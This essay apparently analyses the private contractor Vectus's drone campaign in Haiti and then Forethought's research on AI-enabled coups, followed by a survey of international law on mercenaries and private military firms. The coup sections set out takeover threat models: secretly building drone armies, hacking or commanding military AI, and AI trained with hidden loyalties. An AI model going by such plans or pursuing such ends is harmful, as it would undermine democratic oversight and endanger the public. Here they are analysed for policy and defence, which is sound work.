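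The fee is secret, but the estimates are close. An official quoted in Miami Herald's *Haiti wants to hire private firm to collect border taxes* put it at $50 million for one year. The Haitian rights group FJKL put it at $52 million, of which the government had paid $35.5 million within eight months, according to Haitian Truth's *Haitian PM slammed for signing millions in foreign contracts that ‘undermine sovereignty’*. FJKL's figure comes to about $260,000 for each of 200 people, though the price also covered helicopters and drones. FJKL expected the contract to end in March 2026, but Vectus was still there that December, so the government has apparently extended it.

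The American government says it neither pays for nor supervises the campaign, but the US ambassador confirmed that the State Department had licensed Vectus to export defence services to Haiti. American officers have also developed closer ties with the company. In July 2026 Colonel Justin Gorkowski, a US military adviser, told Congress that a task force officer would join the operations centre of the Gang Suppression Force, the UN-backed foreign force in Haiti. He called the task force "a tremendous partner", according to the Straits Times article *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm*.

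### Who chooses the targets

Il Post describes pilots using headsets to steer these drones remotely until they explode. There are no reports of drones in Haiti selecting their own targets, so a person decides on each attack.

It is much less clear who that person is. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the prime minister controls the task force, but that other countries have received no information about its mandate or members. Vectus told the Miami Herald that the task force uses its advice. Amnesty International's *Haiti* asked the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. A Haitian officer may approve every target, or a contractor may do so in practice.

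There is also no sign that anyone has been held accountable for a death. In August 2026 the UN said it had received no information about any investigation into casualties from security operations, including those involving the company, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026). Haiti opened a judicial unit for mass crimes in May, but three months later the UN was still urging it to start its first cases. The UN human rights office thinks the drone and helicopter attacks could be targeted killings that violate human rights law.

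American officials have not supplied the missing information. A State Department official told Reuters that Americans working for Vectus in Haiti did not have to disclose their activities because they worked for a foreign government. Gorkowski told Congress that he did not know of specific civilian death tolls, and another official said that the United States relied on human rights organisations for casualty reports.

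### Operations, strikes and deaths

Human Rights Watch (2026), quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026), found that drones killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. It analysed attacks reported by organisations working in the country. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. The attacks injured another 738 people.

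Those 60 deaths are just under 5 per cent of the total, but this is a minimum, because someone has to decide whether a man killed in a gang-held street was a gang member, and the security forces have an interest in saying that he was. Gang members and relatives of the dead told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Gangs have an interest in overstating civilian deaths, so the true number remains uncertain.

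On 20 September 2025, security forces used two drones to attack a gang leader's birthday party in the Simon Pelé district, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), a report by the Haitian rights group RNDDH. Human Rights Watch counted ten people outside the gang among the dead, nine of them children.

By October 2026 the task force had carried out more than 2,000 strikes, according to Paton Walsh and Hu (2026), who reported from Port-au-Prince for CNN. If operations continued at 20 a month after January, there would have been about 320 by mid-October, which works out to roughly six strikes per operation. Il Post divides deaths by operations, counting each operation as a single drone, and gets almost nine deaths per drone. It notes that this is high compared with Ukraine, where such a drone usually kills one person. At six strikes per operation, the same toll would mean between one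 and two deaths per strike.

Later UN figures suggest that drones hit fewer civilians in the spring of 2026. They killed or injured 69 people unconnected to gangs between January and March, and nine, including six children, between April and June, according to *Haiti* (2026), a statement from BINUH, the UN office there. Gorkowski said that the strikes were becoming more discriminate, which would explain the fall. It could also reflect fewer strikes in crowded areas, or casualties missed because rights workers cannot reach every site. Paton Walsh and Hu calculated from the UN's reports that drones had killed 85 civilians since the campaign began.

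Hardly any police died in the operations. Security operations of all kinds killed 1,149 people in the first quarter of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Rep. Castro Urges Oversight of Erik Prince’s ‘Drone War’ in Haiti*, and one police officer died in them. But the drones have endangered their users. One exploded by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers, and three Salvadoran soldiers died in 2026 while handling another.

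### Gains in the capital and losses elsewhere

The UN concluded in September 2026 that security operations had "contributed to halting the expansion of gangs in Port-au-Prince" and had cleared some areas, including parts of the city centre. AFP's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown* reported that UN experts had reached a similar conclusion in June. Prince told CNN that the police used to lose a truck a week to ambushes but no longer did, because drones and helicopters now supported them. Wooster told the senators that the drones let the police fight at night, and that without the company Haiti would be much closer to collapse.

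These claims are credible, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from drones. Police units fought on the ground throughout, and the first troops of the Gang Suppression Force arrived in April 2026. The gangs also already held up to nine-tenths of the city, so they had little left to take.

In August 2025 Prince told Reuters that he expected to take control of Haiti's major roads from the gangs in about a year. He said he would count it a success when someone could drive an unarmoured car from Port-au-Prince to Cap-Haïtien, on the north coast, without gangs stopping it. In October 2026 gang checkpoints still blocked that road.

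The gangs gained ground outside the capital. A United Nations report to the Security Council (2026) describes growing violence in the Artibonite and Centre departments and its spread into the South-East. It calls the security gains in Port-au-Prince "partial and fragile". The drones may have pushed some gangs out of the city, but gangs were active in Artibonite before the campaign began, so the drones cannot account for all of the violence outside the capital.

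Prince also argues that wars are won by removing many enemy fighters. If all the other 1,183 people in Human Rights Watch's count belonged to gangs, the campaign had killed the equivalent of a tenth of Wooster's 12,000 in under a year. But gangs can recruit replacements. Forced recruitment of children tripled over the past year, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of gang members are minors. A police commander told CNN that gangs under attack leave their youngest members behind with orders to fight to the end.

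Holding captured places has been harder than reaching them. In early 2026 security forces spent two hours in a house linked to Jimmy Chérizier, the spokesman of the main gang coalition, then blew it up and left. A source close to the operation told the Miami Herald that it showed the task force could go wherever it wanted. In September Prince's men flew by helicopter into Bois d'Avril, a hamlet south of the capital, where they and the police fought a gang for hours. Residents cheered and burned the gang's barricades, but a month later it was still too dangerous for them to move back.

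In Mann's terms, the company extended the government's striking radius across the city and did much less for its control radius.

### Why residents inform, or keep quiet

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains why controlling territory requires people on the ground. A force that wants to punish only its enemy's helpers has to know who they are, and usually only their neighbours can identify them. But an informer risks death if the other side finds out, so most people give names only to a force that can protect them. A force therefore gets good information mainly after it has gained some control. Without that information, it tends to hit the wrong people. Staying out of the conflict then no longer keeps residents safe, and they have less reason to abandon the group present in their area.

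Kalyvas tested this in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, by reconstructing the killings in each village during the German occupation in the Second World War. Selective killings were most common where one side was dominant but not fully in control, since that side could protect informers and still had enemies to find. They were rare where control was evenly divided, because few people dared to inform.

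Many residents of Port-au-Prince are in danger whether they inform on a gang or are suspected of helping one. A drone can kill the gunman at the end of the street, but it can't stay to protect whoever reported him. Mobs and self-defence groups killed at least 87 people in the period covered by the UN's July report, some of them suspected gang collaborators. A family living beside a gang leader may die in a strike whether or not it has helped him.

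An informer may have helped police kill Mathias Saintil, who led a gang in the Cité Soleil slum and died on 5 November 2026. The Miami Herald attributed his death to a drone. But a witness quoted in Haïti Liberté's *As Foreign Troops and Mercenaries Step Up Violence in Haiti, Disinformation Surges* (2026) said that a police spy had reported where he was, that officers ambushed his car and shot him, and that a drone hit the car only after he had left it. The outlet is openly hostile to the foreign forces, so its account should be treated with caution. If it is right, the police were able to locate a man in gang territory they did not control. This is consistent with Kalyvas's argument, since some people will always risk informing for money or revenge, but a government cannot rely on such tips to govern a city.

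Statistical studies of other wars have produced different results on the effects of attacks from a distance. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas found in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011) that bombing moved hamlets towards the communist side. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Lyall compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled, and found that rebel attacks fell after the shelling. Both results can be true, because a frightened group may attack less often and still control the village. Small drones are far more accurate than the bombs and shells in these studies, so they should cause less resentment.

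### Could cameras or robots replace police?

A drone's camera supplies some of the information that once came only from neighbours. It can show who is carrying a rifle or guarding a checkpoint, so the pilot can choose a target without knowing the person's name. This works best against gunmen in the open. Gang leaders responded by moving constantly, digging underground shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians, according to Global Initiative research quoted in Small Wars Journal. That may be why the campaign killed many people in its first year but no major leader.

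The American drone campaign in north-western Pakistan had far better surveillance. Johnston and Sarbahi found in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016) that militant attacks fell in areas where strikes took place. But the strikes did not bring North Waziristan, the district they hit most, under government control. The Pakistani army began a major ground offensive there in 2014, ten years after the first American strike in the region.

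Britain had tried something similar in Iraq in 1922, when it put the Royal Air Force in charge of security to save money on troops. Aircraft bombed villages that defied the government, sometimes over unpaid taxes. This let Britain keep a smaller garrison, but it still needed armoured cars and locally recruited soldiers, as well as intelligence officers who lived among the population.

With good surveillance from small drones, a few Haitian police officers might be able to hold a post that once needed dozens. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, from which they could watch everyone heading for the capital. But he doubted that the security forces had enough people to stay in the districts they had recently taken.

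There are no reports of ground robots in Haiti. A robot could watch a junction at night and call for help, but in Ukraine, where armies use thousands of them, people still do nearly all the searching and guarding. Residents of a recaptured district also need someone to take complaints, arrest thieves and judge whether an accusation is true. An AI system might handle some of the paperwork, but residents who fear reprisals would still want to know who will protect them when the gang returns.

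So far, the response in Haiti has been to send more people. El Salvador sent at least 2,000 soldiers in the autumn of 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Dramatischer Staats- und Sicherheitskollaps hält an* (2026), and the Gang Suppression Force was aiming for 5,500. Austin Holmes, who owns a security firm, told the US Senate that lasting security would take 35,000 to 50,000 people. Holmes was promoting a plan to train Haitian forces, so he had a reason to give a high estimate, but even a tenth of his lower figure would be more than 17 times the size of Vectus.

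### Stationary bandits and customs revenue

An armed group with enough people to stay in a territory may start to govern it because governing is profitable. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), after reading about a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects preferred him to roaming bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who keeps other thieves out, gains more by taking a regular share, because people who keep part of their harvest will plant again. He may also pay for roads and courts if they increase what he can tax.

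Suppose a district produces 100 a year untaxed, and output falls by one for every percentage point of tax. A 50 per cent tax then brings in 25 a year, the most any rate can. Seizing everything once brings in 100 and leaves nothing for next year. The bandit therefore gains by settling down only if he expects to last more than four years.

Haiti's gangs partly resemble Olson's stationary bandits. They have set up parallel structures of government, according to *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, an article in a University of Miami law review, and the Miami Herald reports that gangs on the main transport routes receive $60 million to $70 million from the border trade. But they also kidnap and rape people they could be taxing, and burn them out of their homes. Olson's theory suggests they do this because few of them have a secure monopoly. Between April and June 2026, rival gangs fighting over territory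 and revenue killed 463 people in Cité Soleil and the neighbouring plain.

Drone attacks could make this worse by giving gang leaders less reason to plan ahead. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn et al., 2024) found evidence of such an effect in eastern Congo, where armed groups turned to violent theft after the army drove them out of villages they had been taxing. Nobody has shown that this happened in Haiti, but it would fit the spread of raids into the countryside.

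Prince may also gain a financial interest in public order. In August 2025 he told Reuters he had a ten-year deal that included helping to tax imports at the Dominican border, where Haiti once collected half its tax revenue. A Haitian official told the Miami Herald that no contract had been signed. In February 2026 Haiti's audit court approved a ten-year border contract worth about $542 million with two other companies, Evergreen Trading System and Alex Stewart International, according to El Nuevo Día's *Haití destina $542 millones para reforzar seguridad en la frontera* (2026). FJKL says Evergreen has ties to Vectus.

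The government has not published the terms of the payment, and accounts of them differ. CNN reported that Prince's deal gives him 10 per cent of any new customs revenue for ten years. FJKL described a share of 20 per cent of revenue above $458 million for three years and 15 per cent for the next seven, plus 3 per cent of the value of imports. If customs revenue reached $558 million in the first year and both shares were measured from $458 million, the share would be $10 million on CNN's terms and $20 million on FJKL's, not counting the charge on imports.

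Either version gives the contractor a weaker interest in good government than Olson's bandit has. With a 10 per cent share, the contractor recovers a dollar it spends on the border only if that dollar brings in ten dollars of new revenue, and a school or a court in Port-au-Prince may bring in nothing. The East India Company had the whole land revenue of Bengal and an army large enough to collect it. Vectus has a few hundred people at most, and the customs service would still belong to the Haitian state.

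The border work had barely started by the summer of 2026. In June, Evergreen was waiting for its start-up payment, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Evergreen Provides a $13.6 Million Guarantee to the Haitian State* (2026). The plans include drones, helicopters and scanners for three land crossings and three ports. A scanner can find undeclared goods in a lorry, but an officer still has to stop the lorry and collect the duty. Many of the roads from the border also run through gang checkpoints.

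## Whether a company or faction could build an army of machines

Vectus works in Haiti because the government hired it, and its few hundred people could not govern the country themselves. With more capable AI, a company or faction might need neither the government's permission nor a large staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that such AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI.

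The reasoning resembles Noah Smith's forecast about rulers who no longer need soldiers. Forethought extends it to officials and workers, and names the heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers as the most likely plotters.

### What the argument assumes

Forethought considers AI that is better than the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It also assumes that robots can fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

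The amount of AI labour matters as well as its quality. Forethought calculates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, one company could run between 1 billion and 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. Davidson used smaller numbers in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that a company leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of the company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people planning a seizure of power.

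For physical work, the report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Robots would also have to be able to do a soldier's job, which the report acknowledges would take significant technical progress. Judging by their use in Ukraine, robots were much further from meeting the second assumption by late 2026 than AI was from meeting the first.

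### Why a small force can be enough

A small force can overthrow a government without defeating its whole army. Forethought gives examples from Africa, where 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson explains coups with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and hope nobody contradicts them.

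Suppose a battalion commander rates the harm of ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, at 100, and dislikes the plotters enough to rate supporting them as a further harm of 10. If he thinks the coup has a 20 per cent chance of success, he expects a harm of 20 from opposing it and 90 from supporting it, so he opposes it. If a broadcast persuades him that the chance is 60 per cent, he expects a harm of 60 from opposing it and 50 from supporting it, so he goes along with a coup he dislikes. If other commanders reason the same way, their support makes the broadcast's claim true.

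Small forces won in the African examples, but coups often fail. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 of about 400 coup attempts in the second half of the twentieth century succeeded, so nearly half failed. Few of the attempts were in mature democracies. Foreign troops can also reverse a coup, as French troops did in Gabon when they restored the president within days.

A coup of the kind Singh describes is also much easier for a general than for a company. Other officers may believe a general who says the army is behind him. They would have little reason to believe the same claim from a chief executive whose drones had just appeared over the capital, because they would know the army had not sent the drones. The company might have to win by force or intimidation, which takes more machines.

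### A company that builds its own force

In Forethought's scenario, a company's AI systems replace all its employees, first in AI research, then in other office work and finally in physical work. The systems produce years' worth of inventions in months. The company earns trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders and patrol the capital.

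Davidson described two versions of this to 80,000 Hours. In one, factories that supposedly make industrial robots secretly make military drones. In the other, the company openly rebuilds much of the country's industry, and people welcome this because it makes them richer. The company could switch to making weapons within a few months, and the threat of doing so might be enough to win it power.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why arms manufacturers had never used their own weapons to stage a coup. Davidson answered that soldiers have to operate the weapons and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a company would not need other manufacturers to conspire with it if its AI designed most weapons.

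Davidson could not think of a mercenary force that had carried out a coup, and Filan suggested Prigozhin's march as the closest case. Francesco Sforza is a better example, since he used a hired army to make himself duke of Milan. But the republic he overthrew was less than three years old, and his blockade had left the city starving. Private forces have beaten weak states, but it is harder to say whether a company could build a large enough force inside a strong one.

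The report has little on supplies, energy or weapons testing. Davidson guesses that "as few as just 10,000 drones" might be enough. At about $500 each, they would cost only about $5 million. If each had four rotors, they would need 40,000 motors, which a large robotics company could order without seeming suspicious.

Explosives would be harder to explain, because governments commonly license and track them and the company would need ten tonnes at one kilogram per drone. To fight an army for months, it would also need millions of parts, many of which come from China. A small strike force therefore looks affordable, but a private army that could replace a modern state's army does not, unless the company already controls much of industry.

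Rodriguez, who interviewed the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes his idea of converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted civilian factories in wartime. Superintelligent AI would control the robots doing the welding and assembly. Before that stage, it might coach unskilled people through the work by phone.

Wartime industrial conversion was fast but still took years. Ford, with the American government as its customer, began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 and did not produce one aircraft an hour until 1944. Small drones are far simpler than bombers, so a company could probably start making them much sooner. But if it relied on thousands of coached workers at first, any of them could report what they saw.

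**Energy.** Charging 10,000 small drones takes roughly two megawatt-hours of electricity, about what 70 American homes use in a day. The data centres used to design them would use far more, but a leading AI company would have those anyway, so its electricity use wouldn't reveal that it was making weapons. Energy could still limit the open version of the plan, in which the company builds factories across the country.

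**Testing.** Forethought expects one company's AI to do more intellectual work on weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That would speed up design much more than testing. Suppose a new weapon takes eight years to design and another two to build and test prototypes. If AI made the design work 100 times faster, design would take about a month, but the whole project would still take just over two years.

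Better simulations could shorten the trials, but in Ukraine both armies keep changing their jamming. A company planning a coup would have no enemy to practise against, so it would have to guess how its own country's army would respond. Large outdoor trials would also be hard to hide. The company could save time by copying a drone that already worked, but the army might already know how to stop that drone.

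**Secrecy.** According to Forethought, nobody can build a large secret army today mainly because doing so takes many people over a long period. If machines did all the design and manufacturing, nobody inside the company would be left to report the project, but suppliers, customs officers, safety inspectors and intelligence agencies could still report it. The company would also have to keep the secret during the years before full automation, when it still had employees. Davidson told AXRP that a company could not simply tell its staff about a coup and ask them to keep quiet.

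The open version avoids most of this difficulty because only the last few months have to be secret, but it gives the government years to notice that one company is becoming dangerously powerful.

**Early intervention by the state.** In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Davidson whether the government would anticipate such an attempt. Davidson agreed that government oversight of the company's capabilities would be a real protection, but he doubted that it would always be in place. A company can find many excuses for withholding information, and AI might improve so quickly that it catches officials off guard.

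A government that did notice could stop the company in many ways, such as arresting its chief executive, freezing its accounts or cutting off its electricity. A company with trillions of dollars in revenue would depend less on the state than Prigozhin did. But data centres and factories are large and cannot move, so police and soldiers would know where to find them.

After a successful attack on the capital, the company would still have to govern the country. Forethought says robots could replace workers who went on strike, and Davidson suggested that a million drones could follow people around and make sure they worked. Without robots that could do those jobs, the company might be able to kill people across a city without controlling its streets, like the security forces in Port-au-Prince.

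A company therefore seems much less likely to build an army in secret than to expand its industry openly and then suddenly switch to making weapons. Help from inside the government would make either easier. Davidson and Wiblin discussed an alliance in which a president protects the company by not enforcing weapons laws against it. The company could call its products general-purpose robots, and officials could argue for months about whether they were weapons. Forethought also thinks that a head of state or senior officer could abuse military purchasing to build a personal guard of machines.

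### A faction that takes over the state's machines

A faction that uses the army's own machines does not have to finance, build or test them, because the state has already done so. The faction needs either the authority to command them or a way to break into them.

The authority might come from a seemingly harmless rule that military AI must follow orders from the chain of command. Armies have left it to people, such as a tank's crew, to judge whether an order is lawful and refuse it if it isn't. If an army replaces the crew with AI that follows this rule, and the head of state is at the top of the chain, the machines will obey an order from the head of state to surround parliament.

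Davidson told AXRP that it might be legal in the United States to program military robots to follow the president's orders. He thought this would violate the spirit of the Constitution, which limits the president's control of the army, but the text makes the president commander-in-chief and does not mention robots. Filan added that some American lawyers already argue for complete presidential control of the executive branch. A president could therefore have the robots programmed this way openly and defend it as normal military discipline.

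*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (Forethought, 2026) cites South Korea as a recent case in which human refusal mattered. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused orders, and the members voted against martial law within hours. Obedient robots could have kept the members out of the building, though the ground robots of 2026 would have struggled to remove those already inside without injuring them.

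A plotter without the authority to give orders might hack the machines instead. In a scenario from Forethought, a small group of officials has sole access to the best AI for cyberattacks. They disable some of the army's machines, take control of others and use them to impose martial law. Hacking would be easier if a single AI had designed most of the systems, since they might share software and therefore flaws.

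Breaking into enough systems at once could still be very hard. Davidson expects an automated army to contain hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. Contractors would check the designs, and armies already look for foreign interference. Disabling machines is probably easier than commanding them, and disabling them could be enough for a faction that has some loyal troops.

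In either case, the outcome would depend heavily on what the machines outside the faction's control did. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent of an automated force could carry out a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming an army's machines to stay out of politics may therefore protect against misuse but make a coup by a small faction easier.

### Which route needs less new technology

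The faction needs much less than the company. It needs machines that can fight without operators, but only enough of them to intimidate an army that is unsure what to do. It does not need factories without workers, a large lead over every competitor, or AI that can reinvent weapons. Because so many steps are already complete, others also have fewer chances to stop it.

Even this requires more autonomy than armies had in 2026. Nearly all of Ukraine's drones still need pilots and ground crews. A general who wanted to send those drones against his own government would have to persuade people to help him, as coup plotters always have.

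A faction's leader would have to persuade fewer people as each person came to control more machines. If 60 pilots could each fly five bombers, as some Ukrainian pilots do for part of a flight, they could put 300 aircraft over a capital, though they would still need people to load and launch the aircraft. The danger from a faction could therefore grow gradually, well before an army replaces all its soldiers.

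American rules do little to stop a company or faction from building an army of machines. According to Forethought, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military, although the military has reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in its raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in Iran. A recent executive order also gives parts of the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month's lead would not be enough for a coup now, but it could matter if AI began to improve much faster.

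Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He reached it partly by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which multiply to 16 per cent. The estimate covers coups by presidents as well as companies, so it is not a forecast that a company will build a secret army. He saw arguments that either could be the greater danger. A company would have its own best AI by default but would have to hide what it was doing, whereas a president could act in public.

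### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants armies to buy autonomous weapons from several companies, so that no single supplier could turn enough of them against the government. Davidson suggested going further and putting two companies' AI in each robot, one to control it and the other to shut it down if necessary. Independent suppliers could also check each other's systems for hidden loyalties that AI developers might have trained into them.

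The main objection to buying from several suppliers is that they may not be independent. If one AI company is far ahead, all the weapons manufacturers may use its models, and buying from five manufacturers would then give little protection. Forethought recognises this and says that models from different AI companies should design and control the weapons, which might mean accepting worse weapons. Each supplier that can shut down a robot also gives an enemy another way to disable the army.

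Forethought thinks no one should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could divide command by putting junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general would have to go through them to use a large force. Alternatively, orders to a large force could require approval from several people, and a court could veto unlawful ones. Forethought's later proposals also include geofencing, which stops a weapon from working outside a permitted area.

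A force large enough for a coup may be quite small by military standards. If Davidson is right that 10,000 drones would be enough, a limit of 1,000 per officer would mean a plotter needed ten officers. But an army at war would also need ten officers to cooperate to use that many drones, which is about half a day of Ukraine's planned production for 2026. Requiring several approvals can slow the army down. A president who appoints all the officers can also choose ones who will approve.

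Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders. More tentatively, it suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

Wiblin raised with Davidson the objection that an army at war may not accept weapons that pause to check whether an order is constitutional and might refuse it. Davidson replied that human soldiers fight effectively and would still refuse to help with a coup, so AI should be able to do both. This is persuasive for an order to attack parliament, which does not require a split-second decision.

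It is less persuasive when the law is in dispute. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Forethought warns that a leader could use AI to find a legal argument that the army's machines would accept, even if human officers would dismiss it as absurd. Davidson suggested that the machines could predict how reasonable Supreme Court judges acting in good faith would rule, but somebody would still have to decide what counted as reasonable.

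Filan raised the opposite danger, that machines might enforce the law too well. The United States exists because people in Britain's colonies broke British law, and an army of perfectly law-abiding robots might have stopped them. Davidson accepted that automating an army would mean deciding in advance questions that people now settle during a crisis.

Forethought also proposes an off-switch that people can operate remotely and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. This would help if the machines joined a coup. But plotters who got hold of the switch could use it to disable the machines defending the government.

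**Oversight of weapons development.** Forethought argues that private companies should not use powerful AI to develop weapons without government supervision, and that legislatures should supervise the government's own work. Inspectors should judge a factory by what it could make, since a plant that produces delivery drones might quickly switch to armed ones. Such oversight is the most direct protection against a company that builds its own force, but it could bring a large part of the robotics industry under military inspection, including many companies that have no interest in weapons.

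A more basic objection is that the supervisors may be the plotters. A president who controls the inspectors could ignore a friendly company's factory and close a rival's. Forethought proposes involving several branches of government, but acknowledges in later proposals that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to supervise secret military work. AI companies cannot easily provide that supervision instead, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use their models.

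Those proposals would require the American government to keep detailed records of its use of AI, give congressional auditors more capacity to examine that use, and let whistleblowers in national security agencies speak to Congress. Congress could add such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. Forethought concedes that some of its rules might slow the military's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce military capability only slightly. That preference may rule out strict limits on how many machines one person can command.

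## How states license, restrict and counter private force

Most law on private force was written when a private army meant hired men. Governments have outlawed mercenaries, written guidance on military companies, negotiated over autonomous weapons and tried to keep drones away from armed groups. Ukraine, however, has invited private companies to shoot down Russian drones. The same rule can work well against a registered company, which has an address and a bank account, but hardly at all against a cartel, a foreign-sponsored militia or a general planning a coup.

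### Who counts as a mercenary

In the 1960s, former colonial powers and newly independent states hired growing numbers of foreign fighters for wars in Africa. Governments responded with an article on mercenaries in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' rules for international wars. The text, reproduced in ICRC's *Art. 47 of Protocol I*, a teaching page from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines a mercenary as a person who meets six conditions at once:

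- Someone recruited the person specially to fight in an armed conflict.
- The person takes a direct part in the fighting.
- The person's main motive is private gain, and one of the warring parties has promised far more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank.
- The person is neither a national of a warring party nor a resident of territory that one controls.
- The person does not belong to a warring party's armed forces.
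- No other state sent the person on official duty as a member of its armed forces.

A person must meet every condition of the definition to count as a mercenary. The historian Geoffrey Best mocked the definition for being so easy to escape. Völkerrechtsblog's *(Don't) Call 'Em Mercenaries* (2022), which quotes Best, concludes that it excludes almost every well-known modern case, including typical employees of Wagner and Blackwater. A Russian who fought for Wagner in Ukraine, for example, was excluded as a national of one of the countries at war.

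The label also has limited consequences. A mercenary has no right to be a prisoner of war, so his captors can prosecute him just for fighting, though they must give him a fair trial. The protocol does not make it a crime to be a mercenary or to hire one.

The 1989 UN convention on mercenaries makes it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and for mercenaries to take a direct part in the violence. It also counts as a mercenary a foreigner recruited for pay to help overthrow a government or break up a state. This second definition comes closest to covering the coups Forethought describes, but it leaves out a plotter's fellow citizens.

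The *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* (1989) has only 37 parties, according to the UN's record. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are not among them. Mali joined in 2002 but brought in Wagner in 2021.

### Selling drones, pilots or software

The mercenary treaties do not apply when a company sells a militia 500 armed drones and sends no staff, because the company has recruited nobody to fight. This is true even if the drones matter more to the militia than 500 hired riflemen would.

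Pilots fit the definition better. A foreigner hired by a company to fly attack drones takes a direct part in the fighting, even from another continent, and could meet all six conditions. But the company could easily keep its pilots outside the definition by hiring residents of the country at war or by paying roughly what the army pays. Its owners could still make unlimited profits, because the pay condition applies only to the fighters.

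Programmers are even harder to bring under the treaty. Red Cross guidance from 2009 generally treats designing and producing weapons as too indirect to count as taking part in hostilities, although a technician who prepares a particular attack may count. If a company's software chose the targets, the company might employ nobody who fought in the treaty's sense. As machines take over the pilots' work, the law therefore covers fewer of the people responsible for an attack.

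Reformers have mostly tried to widen the range of people who count as mercenaries. Enrique Bernales Ballesteros, the UN's special rapporteur on mercenaries until 2004, wanted the definition to cover military professionals who sell their skills for criminal purposes, including through security companies. The proposal in Völkerrechtsblog would drop the conditions about nationality, special recruitment and unusually high pay. Either change would cover more pilots, but not a company that sold only machines.

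One older treaty, the 1977 mercenary convention of the Organization of African Unity, does require its members to keep out "any equipment destined for mercenary use". A customs officer could stop a shipment of drones under that rule, but only if it was intended for a mercenary.

### The Montreux Document

It makes more sense for states to regulate the service a company provides than to ask whether each employee is a mercenary. Geneva Academy's *The Involvement of Mercenaries and Private Military Security Companies in Armed Conflicts* (2021) draws this distinction, describing private military companies as businesses that provide military or security assistance to states, companies or other organisations.

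The main international text on private military and security companies is the Montreux Document, which 17 states, including the United States, China and Ukraine, agreed in 2008 after talks led by Switzerland and the Red Cross. It restates duties under existing law and, because it is not a treaty, creates no new ones. These duties fall on the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. For instance, a government that hires contractors keeps its own obligations under the laws of war. The document also recommends about 70 good practices, such as licensing, background checks and records of weapons.

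The Montreux Document applies fairly well to machines, because its list of military services includes operating and maintaining weapons systems. It covers a company that flies armed drones, whoever the pilots are, and probably also one that updates the drones' software.

Its weakness is enforcement. Haiti is both Vectus's client and the country where it operates, so most of the duty to supervise the company falls on a government that can barely police its own capital. Vectus's American licence gave the US government some leverage over the company, but officials still relied on human rights groups to count the dead.

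In 2010 the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, drafted a binding convention on private military companies that would have barred states from outsourcing combat. The UN Human Rights Council opened talks that year and began a new round in 2017, but they have produced no treaty. Governments have disagreed about whether any agreement should be binding, and some of those that resist binding rules hire many contractors.

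### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument.

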